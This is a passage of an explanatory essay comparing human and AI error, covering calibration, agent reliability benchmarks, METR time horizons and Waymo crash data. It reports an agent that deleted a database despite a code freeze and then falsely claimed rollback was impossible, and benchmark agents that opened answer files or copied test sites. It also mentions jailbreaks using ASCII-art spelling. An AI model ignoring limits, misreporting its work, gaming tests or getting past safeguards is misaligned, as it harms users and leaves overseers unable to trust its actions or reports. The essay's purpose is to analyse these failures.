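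Reason's categories are hard to apply to an AI agent because they depend on intention. The Replit agent acted against a code freeze that was in its prompt. If a person had done this, it might have been a lapse, a mistake about what the freeze covered, or a violation. An investigator could ask the person which it was, but can't rely on an agent's account of itself. It is therefore safer to classify the agent's failures by what happened, such as whether it left out a required step or took a forbidden one.

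### People are inconsistent too

People doing the same work reach different results, and one person's results can vary from day to day. This is one reason Bell and Swain attach a range to each error probability.

Professional judgement varies in the same way. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an audit at an insurance company in which staff separately assessed the same cases and differed far more than its executives had expected. They call this unwanted variation "noise", which is similar to variance in statistics.

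Inconsistency alone therefore does not distinguish AI systems from people, but much of the human variation has causes that an employer can see and sometimes control. Xing and colleagues describe an experiment in which people carried out a memorised sequence of steps on a computer. They lost their place 2% of the time without interruptions, 4% after a 3-second interruption, 10% after 13 seconds and 14% after 22 seconds. Their rate of other errors stayed at 2% throughout. Designers of offices or cockpits can use this result because it shows when errors become more likely and which kind to look for.

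Air traffic control is a similar example. Pilots repeat a controller's message so that the controller can check they have understood it. They made errors in about 4% of these replies when the message contained around five important items and in more than half when it contained over twenty, so shorter messages are an obvious remedy.

The time of day also seems to matter. Experienced technicians measuring voltage and resistance made errors in 4.5% of readings with digital instruments in the morning and 5.7% in the afternoon. With older analog instruments the figures were 11.1% and 13.7%, so the instrument made a much larger difference than the time of day.

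### Are AI mistakes a different kind of mistake?

In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, published on Schneier on Security in January 2025, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders argue that the important difference between human and AI errors is their type. They say people tend to go wrong at the edge of what they know. A person who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, will do worse when tired, and will often admit to not knowing calculus. A language model's errors, they argue, come at seemingly random times and are spread more evenly across subjects. It might be as likely to fail at calculus as to propose that cabbages eat goats, and it sounds as confident when it is wrong as when it is right.

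Schneier and Sanders support this with examples but do not count errors. A proper test would ask many people and several models the same questions, repeating each question for the models, and record how confident each person and model was. If they are right, how easy people find a question should be a poor predictor of whether a model answers it correctly.

Some evidence comes from a study of older language models, published in *Nature* in 2024. Zhou and colleagues found that the models still failed at some tasks people consider easy, so no level of difficulty was low enough to rule out errors. This supports the worry that AI systems make errors people would not. However, tasks that were easier for people were generally easier for the models too.

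The errors are also not entirely random. When Hägele and colleagues averaged many answers, part of the error remained. Schneier and Sanders's phrase "seemingly random" is therefore more accurate than "random". Someone deciding which tasks to hand over will find an undiscovered stable weakness as hard to plan for as a random one, though testing can eventually reveal the stable one.

Their picture of human error is also incomplete. It fits what Reason calls mistakes, since a person who misunderstands calculus will get several problems wrong. It fits slips and lapses less well, because these happen in tasks that people know thoroughly. Kelly and Boring describe a classroom exercise in which people read the phrase "Paris in the the spring". Many miss the repeated word, although they can all read, and so have no reason to express doubt. A skilled clerk who types an extra zero is just as unaware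 of the error. Human errors at easy tasks are often familiar, which makes them easier to guard against, but the people who make them don't always show doubt.

Schneier and Sanders themselves list several ways in which models resemble people. Small changes in wording can alter a model's answer, as they can alter opinion poll results. Models tend to fall back on familiar names, and some remember the beginning and end of a long document better than the middle. Some tricks that get a model to break its rules, such as claiming that a forbidden request is only a joke, also work on people. But researchers also got a model to answer dangerous questions by spelling out words as pictures made of typed characters, which would not work on a person.

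The comparison is also somewhat out of date. A reader replied to the essay that each generation of models makes different mistakes, in different proportions, and that developers work hardest on the ones that attract attention. The chatbot advice to eat rocks and put glue on pizza, which Schneier and Sanders mention, is poor evidence about models released a year or two later. The evidence supports a narrower claim than theirs: models have failed at tasks where a person would not expect failure, but to some degree they err more on tasks that people find harder, and some of their errors are repeatable.

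### Why a model states a wrong answer confidently

The claim about confidence is about calibration, which is how closely a system's apparent confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated system reports 80% confidence, it is right about 80% of the time. The Replit agent's flat statement that a rollback was impossible is an example of bad calibration, but one case doesn't show how common the problem is.

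In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues offered an explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* based on how developers score models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability $p$ of guessing correctly therefore scores $p$ points on average by guessing and zero by admitting ignorance, so guessing is the better policy however small $p$ is.

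Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both know the answers to 70, and on the other 30 a guess has a 1 in 5 chance of being right. The first model leaves those 30 blank and scores 70. The second guesses on all 30, gets 6 right and 24 wrong, and scores 76. The second model ranks higher, so a developer who trains a model to do well on such tests will encourage it to guess.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose the test should reward an answer only when the model's chance of being right is above some threshold $t$. The penalty that achieves this is $t/(1-t)$ points, because the expected score for answering is then

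$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 75%, each wrong answer costs 3 points. The model that left blanks still scores 70, but the one that guessed now scores 76 − 72 = 4.

This explains guesses that a model could have avoided. It is a weaker explanation when the model gives a high probability to a wrong answer, since by the model's own probabilities, answering would still have the higher expected score even if errors were penalized. To prevent these errors, developers would have to make the probabilities more accurate or give the model a way to look up the answer.

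The same incentive could affect agents. If a test of coding agents gives credit only for finished tasks, an agent that stops to ask whether it may delete something gets no more credit than one that deletes the wrong thing. Training on such scores would favour agents that go ahead without asking. People can also gain from guessing confidently in an exam, but at work their colleagues usually remember who was wrong, so sensible employees learn when to ask.

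### Checks built for human errors

Organisations have long fitted their checks to the errors people make. Schneier and Sanders point out that casinos rotate dealers because people make more mistakes after doing one task for too long, and that hospital staff mark the correct limb before surgery and count the instruments afterwards.

In double-entry bookkeeping, a bookkeeper records each transaction twice, as a debit in one account and a credit in another, and the two totals must agree. If she types $500 on one side and $50 on the other, or forgets one side, the books don't balance. This catches many slips and lapses because a person is unlikely to make the same one twice in a row. It does not catch a transaction that never took place if both entries match. Fraudsters can exploit this, but an honest bookkeeper rarely invents a transaction by accident. A language model might invent one without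 intent to deceive, and its entries could balance. To detect them, an auditor would have to compare the entries with bank statements or receipts.

The pattern of errors also affects how many a human reviewer can catch. In an invented example, a reviewer has time to check 200 of 1,000 documents, and 10 of the 1,000 contain an error. If a person wrote them, the reviewer might check the 200 hardest cases and find 8 of the errors. If an AI system wrote them and its errors are spread evenly, the reviewer would find about 2 in the same 200. The error rate is 1% in both cases, but the reviewer misses 2 errors in the first and about 8 in the second. Reviewers who also look for signs of hesitation lose that guide when every document is worded with equal confidence.

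Experiments with automation suggest that people don't always correct a machine's mistakes, and that reviewers need something to check its advice against. Xing and colleagues mention one in which a decision aid gave wrong advice and every participating pilot made the wrong decision, although an unfamiliar situation and poor information also contributed. In another, air traffic controllers resolved conflicts between aircraft with an automated adviser that was right 80% of the time. Their error rate was 11%, or 6% when a display made the adviser's suggestions easier to understand.

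Even with people, a check works only against errors its designers thought of. Kelly and Boring retell the case of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s. An operator accidentally typed the code for X-rays, noticed, and changed it to the code for an electron beam. The slip and the correction were both ordinary, but the machine's makers had not anticipated that way of making the change. The patient received about 25,000 rads instead of 200. The machine then displayed an error message suggesting that no treatment had taken place, so the operator tried again, and the patient later died.

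One of two responses that Schneier and Sanders suggest to the strangeness of AI errors is to build new checks, such as asking a model the same question several times in different words and combining the answers. This is practical because a machine, unlike a person, doesn't lose patience with repeated questions. Like any averaging, it does little to correct errors that the model repeats.

They also suggest training models to make more human-like mistakes, by penalising unintelligible errors more heavily. This would let organisations keep more of their existing checks, but human-like mistakes can be harder to notice. An answer claiming that cabbages eat goats is hard to predict but very easy to spot, whereas a plausible wrong figure in a financial report may get past several readers. Training that removed only the absurd errors could leave reviewers with fewer errors to find but a smaller chance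 of finding each one. And when an agent deletes a database in seconds, an easily recognisable error is hardly better than a subtle one, because nobody sees the command until it has run.

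## Are AI agents becoming more reliable as they become more capable?

AI agents now succeed at many tasks they failed at two years ago, but a higher success rate does not by itself make them reliable. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton found that reliability improved much less than accuracy up to spring 2026. In newer tests, some models released since then repeat their successes far more often, though others still do not.

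### How the Princeton researchers tested agents

The final version of the study by Rabanser and colleagues covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released in the roughly 24 months up to May 2026. It tests them on two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and each has a short correct answer. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up bookings and changes them under a written policy, and a program then compares the database with the correct final state. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

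Every agent attempted every task five times. The temperature was zero where the provider allowed it, which left other causes of variation such as rounding and server load. To vary the conditions, Rabanser and colleagues then had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rewrite each instruction in five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. They also simulated faults such as timeouts in 20% of tool calls, and changed date formats and the names of data fields. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and another model searched the record for broken rules.

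Twelve metrics summarize the results. Each runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. The ranges below come from Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public leaderboard of the 15 agents.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Agreement between runs on success or failure | 0.55–0.87 |
| Consistency | Action mix | Whether runs use the same kinds of action | 0.77–0.90 |
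| Consistency | Action order | Whether runs take those actions in the same order | 0.58–0.78 |
| Consistency | Resources | Steadiness of cost, time and number of calls | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with tool faults, divided by normal accuracy | 0.81–1.00 |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy with changed formats, divided by normal accuracy | 0.82–1.00 |
| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy with reworded instructions, divided by normal accuracy | 0.76–0.96 |
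| Predictability | Calibration | Match between stated confidence and success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Chance that a success got a higher confidence rating than a failure | 0.54–0.75 |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| Safety | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the violations | 0.39–0.88 |

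The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score.

### The corrected consistency formula

Outcome consistency comes closest to what most people mean by a reliable agent, but the first version of its formula was wrong. Let $\hat{p}$ be the share of runs in which an agent completed a given task. The original formula, as described on Princeton's *Methodology* page, divided the variance of the results by $\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})$, supposedly the largest variance possible at that success rate, and subtracted the ratio from 1. But it used the sample variance, which is meant to estimate the spread of a larger population. For $K$ runs, the sample variance is $K/(K-1)$ times the observed variance, or 1.25 times for five runs.

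Suppose an agent succeeded on four of five runs of a task. The sample variance was 0.20 and the supposed maximum was 0.16, so the formula gave $1 - 1.25 = -0.25$, which the software raised to zero. Every task on which the five runs disagreed scored zero, so an agent that failed once scored no better than one that failed twice.

Four readers independently spotted the mistake. The corrected formula divides the observed variance by 0.25, the largest value it can take at any success rate:

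$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{0.25} = (2\hat{p} - 1)^2$$

A success rate of 0.9 now gives $0.8^2 = 0.64$, and a rate of 0.5 gives 0. A rate of 0.1 also gives 0.64, because an agent that fails nine times in ten is as consistent as one that succeeds nine times in ten. Of the two agents from earlier that each get 60 tasks in 100 right, the one that always fails the same 40 scores 1, and the one with a 60% chance on every task scores 0.04.

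Even the corrected score somewhat overrates erratic agents, because it uses only five runs. An agent with a true 50% chance of success will sometimes succeed or fail in four or five runs by luck, so its average score over many such tasks would be 0.2 instead of 0.

### What improved and what did not

Overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench over the 24 months but hardly rose on GAIA. Princeton reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate on GAIA than the models they replaced, but no more reliable. The results may differ because τ-bench's airline booking system allows only a few valid actions, while a GAIA question about the open web can lead an agent to almost any page.

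Calibration improved noticeably. Older models often predicted success on tasks they then failed, while the confidence of recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models, is closer to their real success rate. But on τ-bench every agent was still overconfident, and only the newer Claude models had improved, and only modestly.

Discrimination has improved less, and it may matter more to anyone supervising an agent. If an agent gets 80% of its tasks right and reports 80% confidence on every one, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help its supervisor decide which tasks to check. The most accurate agent on the tracker, with 80% accuracy, scored 0.54 on discrimination, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On GAIA, discrimination got worse in some of the latest models.

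Recent models also broke fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench is still a wrong charge or refund, a serious weakness in a customer-service agent. The best compliance score is 0.99, which means the agent broke a rule in one task out of a hundred.

Agents tended to use the same kinds of action on every run but in a different order. The change in order need not affect the result, but it makes an agent's work harder to audit. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways of solving a problem. Another likely factor is that weak agents fail consistently. The least accurate agent on the tracker completes 16.7% of its tasks but has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while an agent with 50.3% accuracy has the lowest consistency, 0.55.

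Agents handled tool faults well but reworded requests less well. When users phrased the same request differently, the most sensitive agent kept 76% of its normal accuracy and the least sensitive kept 96%. Rewording reduced accuracy more on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of a question can lead to a different web search, which changes every later step.

The high scores for tool faults may partly reflect a mild test. In the published outline of the test software, each fault is followed by up to three retries, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so all three fail only about one time in ten. If the software ran as outlined, only about 2% of calls ended in a lasting fault.

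Agents did worse in a harsher test of changed surroundings. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) tested two older agents, one built on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and one on Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. When the researchers reworded the tasks, the agents reached the same pass-or-fail result in 75% to 90% of comparisons. Larger changes did more harm. In one test, the functions an agent could call used XML instead of JSON, another common data format. The Kimi agent's accuracy fell to 0.1% because it kept producing XML with missing brackets and mismatched tags. In another test, on software repairs, the researchers moved the bug description from the prompt into an issue-tracking tool. The same agent's accuracy fell to about 25%, although it still chose much the same tools.

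A company's engineers might switch to XML during a routine upgrade without thinking of the agent. The near-perfect environment scores at Princeton therefore apply only to the modest changes that Rabanser and colleagues tried. They note that their tests left out changes such as database migrations and new versions of an interface.

### Does enough capability make an agent reliable?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability should be measured separately from capability. They accept that a perfect agent would be reliable anyway, since it would always give the same result and could truthfully report full confidence. But they point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep designing harder tests. They add that two agents with the same accuracy can still differ in whether anyone can tell where they will fail.

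The consistency score is an average of squares, so an agent with overall accuracy $a$ cannot score below $(2a-1)^2$. At 80% accuracy the score can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1, so accuracy is a poor guide to consistency. At 99% accuracy the score cannot fall below 0.96. The objection therefore holds for an agent that succeeds 99% of the time at the work it actually does, but not for most of the agents in the study. Even near-perfect accuracy does not show how severe the remaining failures are.

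The six most accurate agents on the tracker are also the six with the highest overall reliability, so the results don't show that capability and reliability are unrelated. The reliability scores run from 0.69 to 0.87, a range that looks small partly because most robustness scores were already close to 1 and had little room to rise. The finding that reliability lags behind accuracy rests on two sets of tasks, each with a single program around the model, and on an AI judge that may be wrong about which rules were broken. With 26 airline tasks, each task is worth almost four percentage points.

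The GAIA figures needed another correction because agents in the preprint's experiments could open a file containing the correct answers, and many went straight to websites that host copies of the test. The researchers blocked these routes for the final version. Such tests can overstate how well agents perform without access to the answers, unless someone reads the records of what the agents did.

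Consistency isn't always desirable. An agent that produced the same ideas every time would be a poor brainstorming tool. Rabanser and colleagues let users drop a metric that conflicts with their purpose.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A simpler way to separate capability from reliability is to run each task $k$ times and count in two ways. The share of tasks that an agent completes at least once is called pass@k. The share that it completes every time is pass^k, a measure that the designers of τ-bench introduced in 2024. For the agent with a 60% chance on every task, five attempts give

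$$\text{pass@5} = 1 - 0.4^5 \approx 99\%, \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum 5} = 0.6^5 \approx 8\%$$

For the agent that always completes the same 60 tasks, both figures are 60%. When researchers have run a task $n$ times and seen $c$ successes, *WRIT* (2026), a paper on training customer-facing agents, gives the usual estimate of pass^k for that task:

$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The pass^k score is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs in which every run succeeded. Four successes in five runs give a pass^2 of 6/10, because six of the ten possible pairs contain no failure.

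The gap is wide in most published results. On *SWE Atlas* (2026), a set of programming tasks, pass@3 scores were two to three times pass^3 scores. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that a Claude Sonnet model, run five times on 87 tasks, completed 24 at least once but only 12 every time. A leaderboard based on one run per task would count some of the 12 tasks it completed only some of the time as successes and others as failures, by chance.

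The strongest evidence of recent progress comes from *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tested agents on 507 tasks from business workflows, with 20 runs of each. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, succeeded in 46% of runs and had a pass^20 of about 12%. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, succeeded in 58% of runs and had a pass^20 of 47%. The average rose by about a quarter and pass^20 roughly quadrupled. Claude Opus 5 did slightly better still, at 48%. (These estimates give partial credit to tasks that an agent completed in, say, 19 runs of 20. GPT-5.2 completed only 44 of the 507 tasks, or 9%, in all 20.)

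That is a much larger improvement than the Princeton study found, although the two studies used different tasks and measures, and Astra and Opus 5 came out too late for the Princeton study. The improvement also isn't general, and some new models that can solve most of the tasks still don't do so consistently. Kimi K3, a 2026 model, completed 94% of the tasks at least once but had a pass^20 of only 18%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the two figures were 87% and 22%.

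Two of the strongest models illustrate the difference on *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a set of programming tasks in unfamiliar software. In five runs, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks and every time on 9. Astra did so at least once on 36 and every time on 15. Opus 5.5 would suit a programmer who can test several attempts and keep the best, while Astra would suit a company that lets the agent act once without review.

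A steady benchmark score can hide large differences between runs of the same task. Claude Fable 5.1's results varied the most within individual tasks, but its total score was the most stable of any model, moving by only 0.4 points, because lucky runs on some tasks offset unlucky runs on others. Each customer sees only one run, so this averaging doesn't help them.

### Longer tasks

The Princeton tests stopped agents after five or ten minutes. Companies want agents to work for hours, and every further step is another chance to fail. If a task has $n$ steps, each step succeeds independently with probability $p$, and any failure ruins the task, the chance of completing it is $p^n$.

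| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A mistake often doesn't ruin a task, because an agent may be able to notice and repair it. If an agent succeeds at 99% of steps and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, its effective success rate rises to 99.9% per step, and its chance of completing a 100-step task rises from 37% to 90%. With a vote at every step, one research system has completed more than a million steps without an error. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, attributes the growing length of the tasks that agents can complete mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

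In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a version of the formula that uses time in place of steps. Suppose an agent has the same small chance of failing in each minute of a task, where the minutes are those that a human expert would need. Its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is then

$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

where $\lambda$ is the failure rate. Radioactive atoms decay by the same law, so an agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For any other success rate $q$, the length is a fixed fraction of the half-life:

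$$\frac{t_q}{t_{50\%}} = \frac{\ln q}{\ln 0.5}$$

On this model, the task length an agent can handle with 80% success is 0.32 of the length it can handle with 50% success. For 99% success, the fraction is about 1/70. An agent that completes half of all 16-hour tasks would therefore complete 80% of tasks lasting just over 5 hours, 99% of those lasting 14 minutes, and 99.9% of those lasting 83 seconds.

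### What METR's time horizons show

METR measures an agent's 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and skilled people attempt most of them to establish how long they take. The agent gets six runs at each task, and METR fits a curve of its success rate against human time. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent can work alone. Agents usually finish much faster than people.

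In May 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and its 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes. Ord's model, which assumes a constant failure rate, predicts a 50% horizon of less than 10 hours for an agent with that 80% horizon. Mythos Preview therefore did better on long tasks than Ord's model would predict from its record on shorter ones.

A likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at about a third, and gave mixed results on the rest. Some short tasks will also be beyond an agent, which lowers its 80% horizon, while some long ones will be easy for it. Ord's curve can at best describe an average over many tasks, so an agent doesn't necessarily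 have a 50% chance of completing a particular task whose length matches its horizon. An owner who learned which tasks the agent always completes could rely on it for those.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found another departure from a constant rate. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for the AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes, but above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with task length. Extending a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

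The comparison for Mythos Preview is also rough because its 50% figure lies at the limit of what METR can measure. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks, which contains too few that the best agents fail. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's 12-hour estimate for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a range of 5 to 66 hours. The estimates also depend on choices in the analysis. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

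METR publishes no 99% horizon, although one would be more useful to a company deciding what an agent may do unsupervised. Measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow about as fast as the 50% horizon. If so, Ord's model roughly implies that the 50% horizon must double six times for success at a given task length to rise from 50% to 99%. That would take about three and a half years at the seven months per doubling that METR measured for 2019 to 2025, or about two years at the more recent pace of about four months. The wait would be longer if, as with Mythos Preview, success at short tasks is lower than Ord's model predicts.

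METR published its newest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but the models were weaker where success depends on judgement. When METR had the models design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

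This fits a long-standing criticism of the horizons. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the tasks are too artificial to show much about real work. Software scores them, they involve no dealings with other people or agents, and few of them punish mistakes, all of which METR acknowledges in its own paper. An agent that can try again after breaking something in a test may look more reliable than it would with a live database. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's records of its own staff's work to check the forecasts. He reports that the length of real research task at which OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. His evidence comes mainly from one company, but it concerns the kind of work that the benchmarks are supposed to represent.

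### The missing human comparison

Hardly any of these studies measured how consistent people are on the same tasks. People usually answer more than 90% of GAIA's questions correctly, but that average doesn't show whether two people miss the same questions, or whether one person would miss them again a month later. For most tasks, METR takes its human times only from successful attempts, and for the others it uses experts' estimates or completion times from quality checks. A task can therefore be rated at 16 hours whether nearly every expert who tried it finished or most of them gave up. An agent with a 50% success rate on such tasks might be well below the human rate or close to it. Witkin adds that METR's sample of people was small and biased.

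Repeating the experiment with people is difficult because someone who has solved a problem remembers the answer. Researchers could instead give each τ-bench request to five trained airline clerks, reword it for five more, and compute the same consistency and robustness scores as for the agents. These scores would combine differences between clerks with each clerk's day-to-day variation, but customers encounter both. Without them, researchers can tell whether an agent with an outcome consistency of 0.85 is more consistent than another agent, but not whether it is more consistent than the staff it might replace.

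## Has a learned system been shown to be safer than the people it replaces?

Researchers can compare self-driving cars with human drivers, but they lack a human comparison for most AI agents. Police record people's crashes, governments estimate how many miles people drive, and US regulators require companies to report self-driving cars' crashes. Waymo, a driverless-taxi company, also publishes its mileage. Its record is good evidence that a learned system can injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do, but researchers don't yet know whether it also kills fewer.

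### Three crashes against 58

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had with the number that average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The comparison includes every crash, whoever was at fault.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Waymo's crashes | Crashes expected from people |
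|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 |

The approximate counts in the last two columns come from the reductions Waymo publishes. Waymo reports 94.82% fewer crashes with serious injuries, or 55 fewer. Human drivers would therefore have had about 58 such crashes (55/0.9482), and Waymo had 3.

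A count as small as three can differ substantially from the underlying average by luck. If crashes happen independently at a steady average rate, their count follows a Poisson distribution. An average of 0.62 crashes over this mileage would then produce three or more only 2.5% of the time, and an average of 8.77 would produce three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. These averages are the ends of the 95% interval, so Waymo's underlying rate is uncertain by a factor of about 14. But even 8.77 is only 15% of the human figure of 58, so luck is a very poor explanation of the gap between Waymo and human drivers.

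The evidence from single cities is weaker. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance, and would have had none by chance about 15% of the time.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo bases its estimate of the human crash rate on police-reported crashes and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where its own cars have driven few miles without a human driver, so the results don't extend to freeways. They also don't extend to driving in snow, which is rare in these cities.

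Waymo counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and collide, there is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo's fleet is like one of those drivers. Since the average US crash involves 1.8 vehicles, a benchmark of crashes per mile would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

The next step is to adjust for location, because crash rates are higher in dense areas. Waymo weights the human crash rate in each part of a city by the share of its miles driven there. The human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

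The last step, which applies only to crashes with any reported injury, adjusts for crashes that aren't reported to the police. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the police figure by 0.68. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower than the human rate instead of 82%. The national estimate may be wrong for these five cities, but the main result doesn't depend on it.

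Some of the remaining imperfections bias the comparison against Waymo. The human benchmarks for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags are not corrected for unreported crashes, even though people probably leave more of these unreported than Waymo does.

Other counting rules favour Waymo. The company requests a police report only when its own filing to NHTSA described an injury as serious or fatal, so it could miss an injury that it rated as moderate but the police rated as serious. If it can't get the police report in time, it marks the crash as "unknown" and leaves it out of the serious-injury count. That count is only three, so three more crashes would double Waymo's rate, though it would still be about 90% below the human one.

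The time of day could bias the comparison in either direction. People crash more often late at night, but the official mileage figures are annual averages, so Waymo can't match the benchmark to the hours when its taxis are busy.

Another problem, raised by Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, is that Waymo's cars carry no passenger for about half their mileage in California. A robotaxi that is empty half the time and carries one person the other half has an average of 0.5 people in it. An ordinary taxi that also carries one passenger half the time averages 1.5, because it always has a driver, so Koopman would expect three times as much harm to its occupants.

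Empty seats must account for some of the reduction in injuries, but not all of it. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off an airbag were also 82% less frequent. Empty seats don't protect pedestrians either, yet Waymo's cars had 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with 93 expected from human drivers.

### Checks from outside the company

In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues used similar methods to analyse Waymo's first 56.7 million rider-only miles. They found significantly lower rates of crashes with injuries, serious injuries and airbag deployments than for human drivers. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96% less frequent (confidence interval 87% to 99%). Waymo did not do significantly worse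 than people in any of the 11 crash types.

The study passed peer review, but Waymo employees helped write it, including Trent Victor, the company's director of safety research. Waymo publishes a list of its crashes, which anyone can match with the reports at NHTSA, but the mileage comes only from the company.

The most thorough independent check is from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024, which covered 977 incidents involving several companies' self-driving cars after duplicates were removed. They excluded about a quarter, such as those on private property or with a person driving. From the descriptions of the remaining 736, they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the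 police, and answered yes or maybe for 22%.

After Teoh and colleagues excluded Waymo crashes they judged too minor to report, 64 driverless crashes remained in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas and years. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The exclusions were subjective, but human drivers would have had about 200 crashes over the same distance, so about 136 Waymo crashes would have to have been wrongly excluded to erase the gap.

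IIHS found a much smaller advantage in San Francisco, where Waymo's rate was 35% lower. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample was small. The San Francisco figure may understate Waymo's advantage because Teoh and colleagues used human crash rates for whole urban areas, without adjusting for where Waymo drives. If Waymo's cars spent most of their time in the dense centre, people driving there would have crashed at a higher rate than the one used for comparison.

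David Harkey, the president of IIHS, concluded that the cars are safer "on a limited scale", but that the current data collection system couldn't monitor a large expansion. The conclusion also applies only to Waymo, the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). Teoh and colleagues attributed 50 police-reportable crashes to Cruise, a former competitor, but nobody can calculate a crash rate without its mileage.

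Other researchers are less convinced. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, interviewed several of them six months before the IIHS study came out. Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's centre for transportation technology, said he hadn't seen an unbiased, transparent analysis and would like controlled experiments. The IIHS study partly addresses his first concern but doesn't provide the controlled experiments he wants.

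Missy Cummings of George Mason University objects that remote staff help the cars in difficult situations, and that the public doesn't know how often. Waymo replies that an outside auditor found its remote assistance in line with industry practice, but that finding doesn't show how often staff help. The low crash rate therefore reflects the work of remote staff as well as the software.

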